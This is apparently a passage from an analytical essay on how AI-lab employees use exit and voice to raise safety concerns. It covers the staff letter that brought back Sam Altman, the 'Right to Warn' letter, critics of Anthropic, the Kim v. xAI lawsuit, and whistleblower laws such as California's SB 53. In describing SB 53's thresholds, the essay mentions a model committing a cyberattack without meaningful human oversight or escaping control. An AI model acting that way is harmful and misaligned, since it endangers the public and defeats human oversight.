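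Hirschman's best-known point is that easy exit can weaken voice. He noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad despite competition from trucks, because the customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained loudest, had switched. A developer may likewise lose its most worried researchers if they can easily find other jobs. But a complaint from someone who can easily leave is harder to ignore, so exit can strengthen voice as long as people only threaten it.

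Hirschman also discussed officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in President Johnson's government. Their colleagues came to expect their objections and could therefore discount them. He thought such people find it harder to resign as things get worse, because they become more convinced that they are preventing something worse. The same could happen to a safety researcher who believes her employer is a careful developer. If she treats every new danger as another reason to stay, evidence of danger will never make her leave. She could guard against this by writing down in advance what would make her resign.

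### The letter that brought Altman back

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. By Monday morning, more than 500 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned (Shontell, 2023, *The OpenAI saga is far from over*). By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (Irish Times, 2023). Feldman and colleagues report 91%, which probably comes from a few hours earlier. One signatory, Ilya Sutskever, had himself voted to dismiss Altman.

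The employees had a lot of money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital were offering to buy staff shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The offer was due to close in early December, and no money had changed hands. Shontell called the deal "as good as dead" without Altman, and understood that one of the investment firms had helped draft the letter. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that Thrive was pressing ahead on the assumption that it could bring Altman back.

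Almost every explanation predicts that staff would sign the letter. As owners they wanted the sale, and as workers they wanted the company to survive. An explanation based only on conflict of interest would rest on the same shares. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement*, the letter accused the board of jeopardising OpenAI's mission, so people who believed in OpenAI as a careful developer could sign in good conscience. The board had also told staff very little about why it acted. Only professional duty makes no clear prediction, because the dispute was not about a particular danger that anyone had a duty to report.

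Wanting to save the sale cannot by itself explain why people signed. If 200 of the 770 had joined too recently to sell any shares, at least 177 of them, or 88%, must have signed, because only 23 people didn't. They may have worried about the value of shares they hoped to sell later, but they had no payment coming in December.

The letter's signatories used exit as a threat, which was easy to make because, according to PYMNTS, they said Microsoft had promised them all jobs. The threat may have been partly a bluff. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) relayed a Business Insider report that staff disliked the idea of working for Microsoft and feared losing money if they went.

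The late signatures are the weakest evidence of what people wanted, because once 600 colleagues had signed and Altman looked likely to return, anyone who held out risked being one of the few employees known to have opposed him. The order in which people signed, matched to their rank, team and shares, would be much better evidence than the total number of signatures. If managers and employees with large shareholdings signed first, that would fit Wright's theory. But only a comparison of managers and researchers with equal holdings could show that authority mattered as well as money.

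### Thirteen signatures

Seven months later, on 4 June 2024, a much smaller group of employees published a very different letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Its 13 signatories, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, argued that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight, and that confidentiality agreements stopped employees from raising concerns with anyone except the companies. They wanted companies to give up bans on criticism, set up anonymous channels to the board, regulators and an independent body, and allow open criticism as long as trade secrets were protected. They also wanted companies to promise not to punish staff who went public with confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

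Four of the five signatories who still worked at a developer stayed anonymous, compared with two of the eight who had left. We would expect this if dependence on an employer keeps people quiet. Share ownership explains the gap less well, because former employees can own as many shares as current ones. But a salary is also an ordinary financial interest, so we can't use the pattern to distinguish Wright's explanation from Yampolskiy's. With only 13 people, a gap at least this wide in the same direction would also appear about one time in twelve even if current and former staff were equally likely to ask for anonymity.

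Neel Nanda was the only current employee to sign the Right to Warn letter under his own name, and he now runs a research team at Google DeepMind, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. So at least one person spoke openly and kept his career, though it probably helped that the letter's main grievances concerned OpenAI.

Critics noticed how little the group disclosed. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one specific complaint in the newspaper article that accompanied the letter, a belief among some employees that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. A vague letter is what we would expect if the developers control information effectively, and Daniel Kokotajlo said he was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined OpenAI. But the letter would also have been vague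 if the group had known of no hidden danger.

Two of the signatories, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, both formerly of OpenAI, joined Anthropic after publicly warning that developers could not be relied on to share what they know. Class location doesn't explain this move well, since they went back to being employees of the same kind of company. It makes sense if they thought Anthropic was more careful, but a good salary and the chance to work on the newest models would also explain it.

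OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record on safety and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It pointed to an anonymous hotline it had opened that spring. In October 2024 it published its policy on raising concerns, which prohibits retaliation. AIWI, which campaigns for AI whistleblowers, doubts that this prohibition is legally binding.

### Anthropic and its former allies

Anthropic's seven founders also used exit when they left OpenAI, mainly because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Most of their early staff came from the AI safety community, the researchers and policy experts who work on the dangers of AI. Nolan reported for Fortune that by November 2026 prominent members of that community had openly broken with Anthropic. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks, said that many researchers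 he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely "to get everyone killed". On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters, including Coxon, stood outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters and demanded a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI autonomously.

Anthropic's spokesperson answered that the company has tried to show a developer can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially. The spokesperson said the company remains "true to our vision" of systems that put safety and humans at the centre.

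People from the same community, many with similar ideas, now disagree about Anthropic, and those inside it have become rich. This split fits Wright's theory, but the other explanations also predict that insiders will think better of the company than outsiders do. People who trusted its approach were more likely to apply, those who lost their trust have left, and those who remain may have seen safeguards that outsiders haven't. The critics can have interests too, since outside benchmarks become more valuable when people stop trusting a developer's own.

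The disagreement may also have little to do with anyone's position, since two researchers who own no shares in any company could still disagree about how hard the safety problem is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, argues that people's opinions of the company depend on how hard they think the problem is. Anthropic looks like the right kind of company if operational excellence and real concern for safety are mostly enough, but it can be the best of the developers and still be inadequate if the problem goes well beyond what its methods can solve.

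Of these explanations, professional duty fits this case least well. If AI safety had a shared standard of acceptable risk, as structural engineers have for bridges, people from the same community should have reached more similar conclusions about the same company.

Following the same people over time would help here too. If people join Anthropic because of their beliefs, their opinion of it should be favourable before they apply and change little afterwards. If shares or authority shape their opinion, it should improve after they join. Researchers who turned down an offer would make a good comparison group, because Anthropic wanted to hire them too.

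### Staff who stayed

There seems to be no well-documented public case of safety staff at a leading developer reversing a release decision while staying in their jobs, though it may have happened. When a staff member's objection succeeds, the company fixes the model or launches it a month late, and nobody outside learns why. A failed objection is more likely to end in a resignation letter or a lawsuit. Public cases may therefore make exit look more common, and voice less effective, than they are.

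The closest well-known success is Google's withdrawal from Project Maven in 2018. Gnisa notes that engineers signed letters and that a development team responsible for part of the work refused to do it. The team stayed at the company and withheld something Google needed, the kind of power Wright thought exploited workers have. Duty explains the refusal equally well, because the engineers objected to what the product was for. The contract was a very small part of Google's business, so their shares gave them little reason to stay quiet. But these engineers built products and were not safety staff, and they didn't have to persuade Google to hold back a flagship model.

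Devin Kim, who is suing Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, is closer to Ben. Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026) sets out his allegations. Kim joined xAI in April 2024 and was promoted that December to lead research tools and oversee a team. He says he repeatedly warned that the company's model, Grok, could help people build bombs or biological weapons, and proposed stronger tests and training. According to the complaint, his supervisor told him that "AI safety is useless" and fired him in September 2025, the week he planned to present his concerns to the company's leaders.

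Kim's lawyers wrote this account to win a case, and no court had tested it when they filed it in June 2026. If it is accurate, it goes against Wright's prediction that authority makes employees more sympathetic to management. Kim was promoted and given his own team, and he used the promotion "as an opportunity to advocate for AI safety". He had also chosen xAI after asking about its approach to safety, which suggests that his values came before his class location.

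Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe a case involving someone more senior. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. OpenAI says it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male employee and that her objections were unrelated. She denies the discrimination. Both cases show, at most, that people with authority sometimes object. Journalists are more likely to hear about a dismissed executive than a dismissed researcher, so we can't infer from two cases which group objects more often.

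### Changing the cost of speaking

Whistleblower laws offer a better test than any single dispute, because they make it safer to speak while leaving everyone's job, rank and shares unchanged. On a strict reading of Wright, such a law might change class relations slightly, because it limits the power to dismiss people, which is part of what makes an employer an employer. But the change is the same for Ana and Ben, so their positions relative to each other stay the same.

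The earlier example of the invented employees gives a rough idea of what to expect. Suppose legal protection cuts Ana's risk of dismissal from 5% to 1% and Ben's from 3% to 0.6%, and nothing else changes.

| | Expected loss from objecting, without protection | With protection | Reduction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Ana** | $110,000 | $30,000 | 73% |
| **Ben** | $120,000 | $72,000 | 40% |
| **Chitra** | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | None |

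If financial interests drive their conduct, protection should increase objections most among researchers like Ana, less among team leaders and hardly at all among executives with large vested holdings. If people stay silent because they believe in a careful developer, or because they have never seen the alarming result, protection should make little difference at any rank. People with a strong sense of duty who had kept quiet out of fear should object more once protected, however many shares they own.

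The test separates the effects of money and belief better than it separates those of class and money. To separate class from money, researchers would have to compare Ben with a colleague who has the same pay and shares but manages nobody. If the law protected both equally and Ben still objected less than his colleague, his authority would be a likelier reason than money.

California's SB 53 gives whistleblowers two levels of protection. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee is protected when reporting a breach of the law itself, such as a developer's failure to follow its published safety framework. Only staff who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents are also protected when reporting a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. It is unclear how many people this second group includes, and readings range from only part of the safety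 team to everyone who works on information security.

The danger must also threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. Ana's result about biological weapons would probably qualify, but a model that helped a human hacker shut down a hospital network might not.

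Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, give the person who reported a monthly update, and tell the board about reports and responses every quarter. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and, if successful, recover their lawyers' fees. The state can fine a developer at most $10,000 for retaliation, which is 0.002% of the $500 million in annual revenue that makes a developer "large". Contractors have no protection because lawmakers removed them from the bill before it passed, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Developers often use contractors to test models for dangers, so some of the people best placed to notice a problem can't safely report it.

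In the European Union, a 2019 directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, and since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a researcher whose employer ignores such a risk may be able to report a breach without predicting 50 deaths. The directive protects contractors and shareholders as well as employees, and it also covers relatives. SB 53 does not cover relatives, which the Institute for Law & AI regrets because spouses in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in AI. Someone whose wife works for the same developer has a mediated tie of the kind Wright described, because both their jobs are at risk.

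US Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no law has been broken. It would also let them sue in court instead of going to private arbitration, and claim double back pay. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Neither proposal had become law when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August. In October, according to Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026), three members of the House introduced a broader bill to protect whistleblowers at any company the Federal Trade Commission regulates.

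Until Congress acts, federal law protects AI whistleblowers mainly when they report other kinds of wrongdoing. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that employees of publicly traded companies may be protected under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act if they report securities fraud. Anthropic's staff therefore gained some protection when the company listed in November 2026, for example if they report that it has misled investors about a model's risks. The listing also made their shares tradable, which makes it hard to study the effect of the legal protection separately.

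There is little public evidence that anyone has used the new laws. The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came from an outside watchdog group, the Midas Project. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the group had accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments by releasing a coding model that OpenAI rated as a high cybersecurity risk. The group had no jobs or shares at OpenAI to lose, so all five explanations are consistent with its speaking first.

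Kim's lawsuit relies on California's older whistleblower law because xAI dismissed him before SB 53 took effect. The older law covers only reports of illegal conduct, so his lawyers argue that his warnings about weapons and bias were warnings that xAI would break laws on arms, discrimination and consumer protection. Under SB 53, he could have reported a catastrophic danger without alleging illegal conduct, but only if a court agreed that someone who led research tools was responsible for managing such risks.

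Most reports under SB 53 will probably stay inside the companies, where the public can't count them, but the boards of large developers must now receive a summary every quarter. If the boards published how many reports came from researchers, team leaders and executives, without naming anyone, outsiders could start to check whether legal protection changes what people at each rank say.
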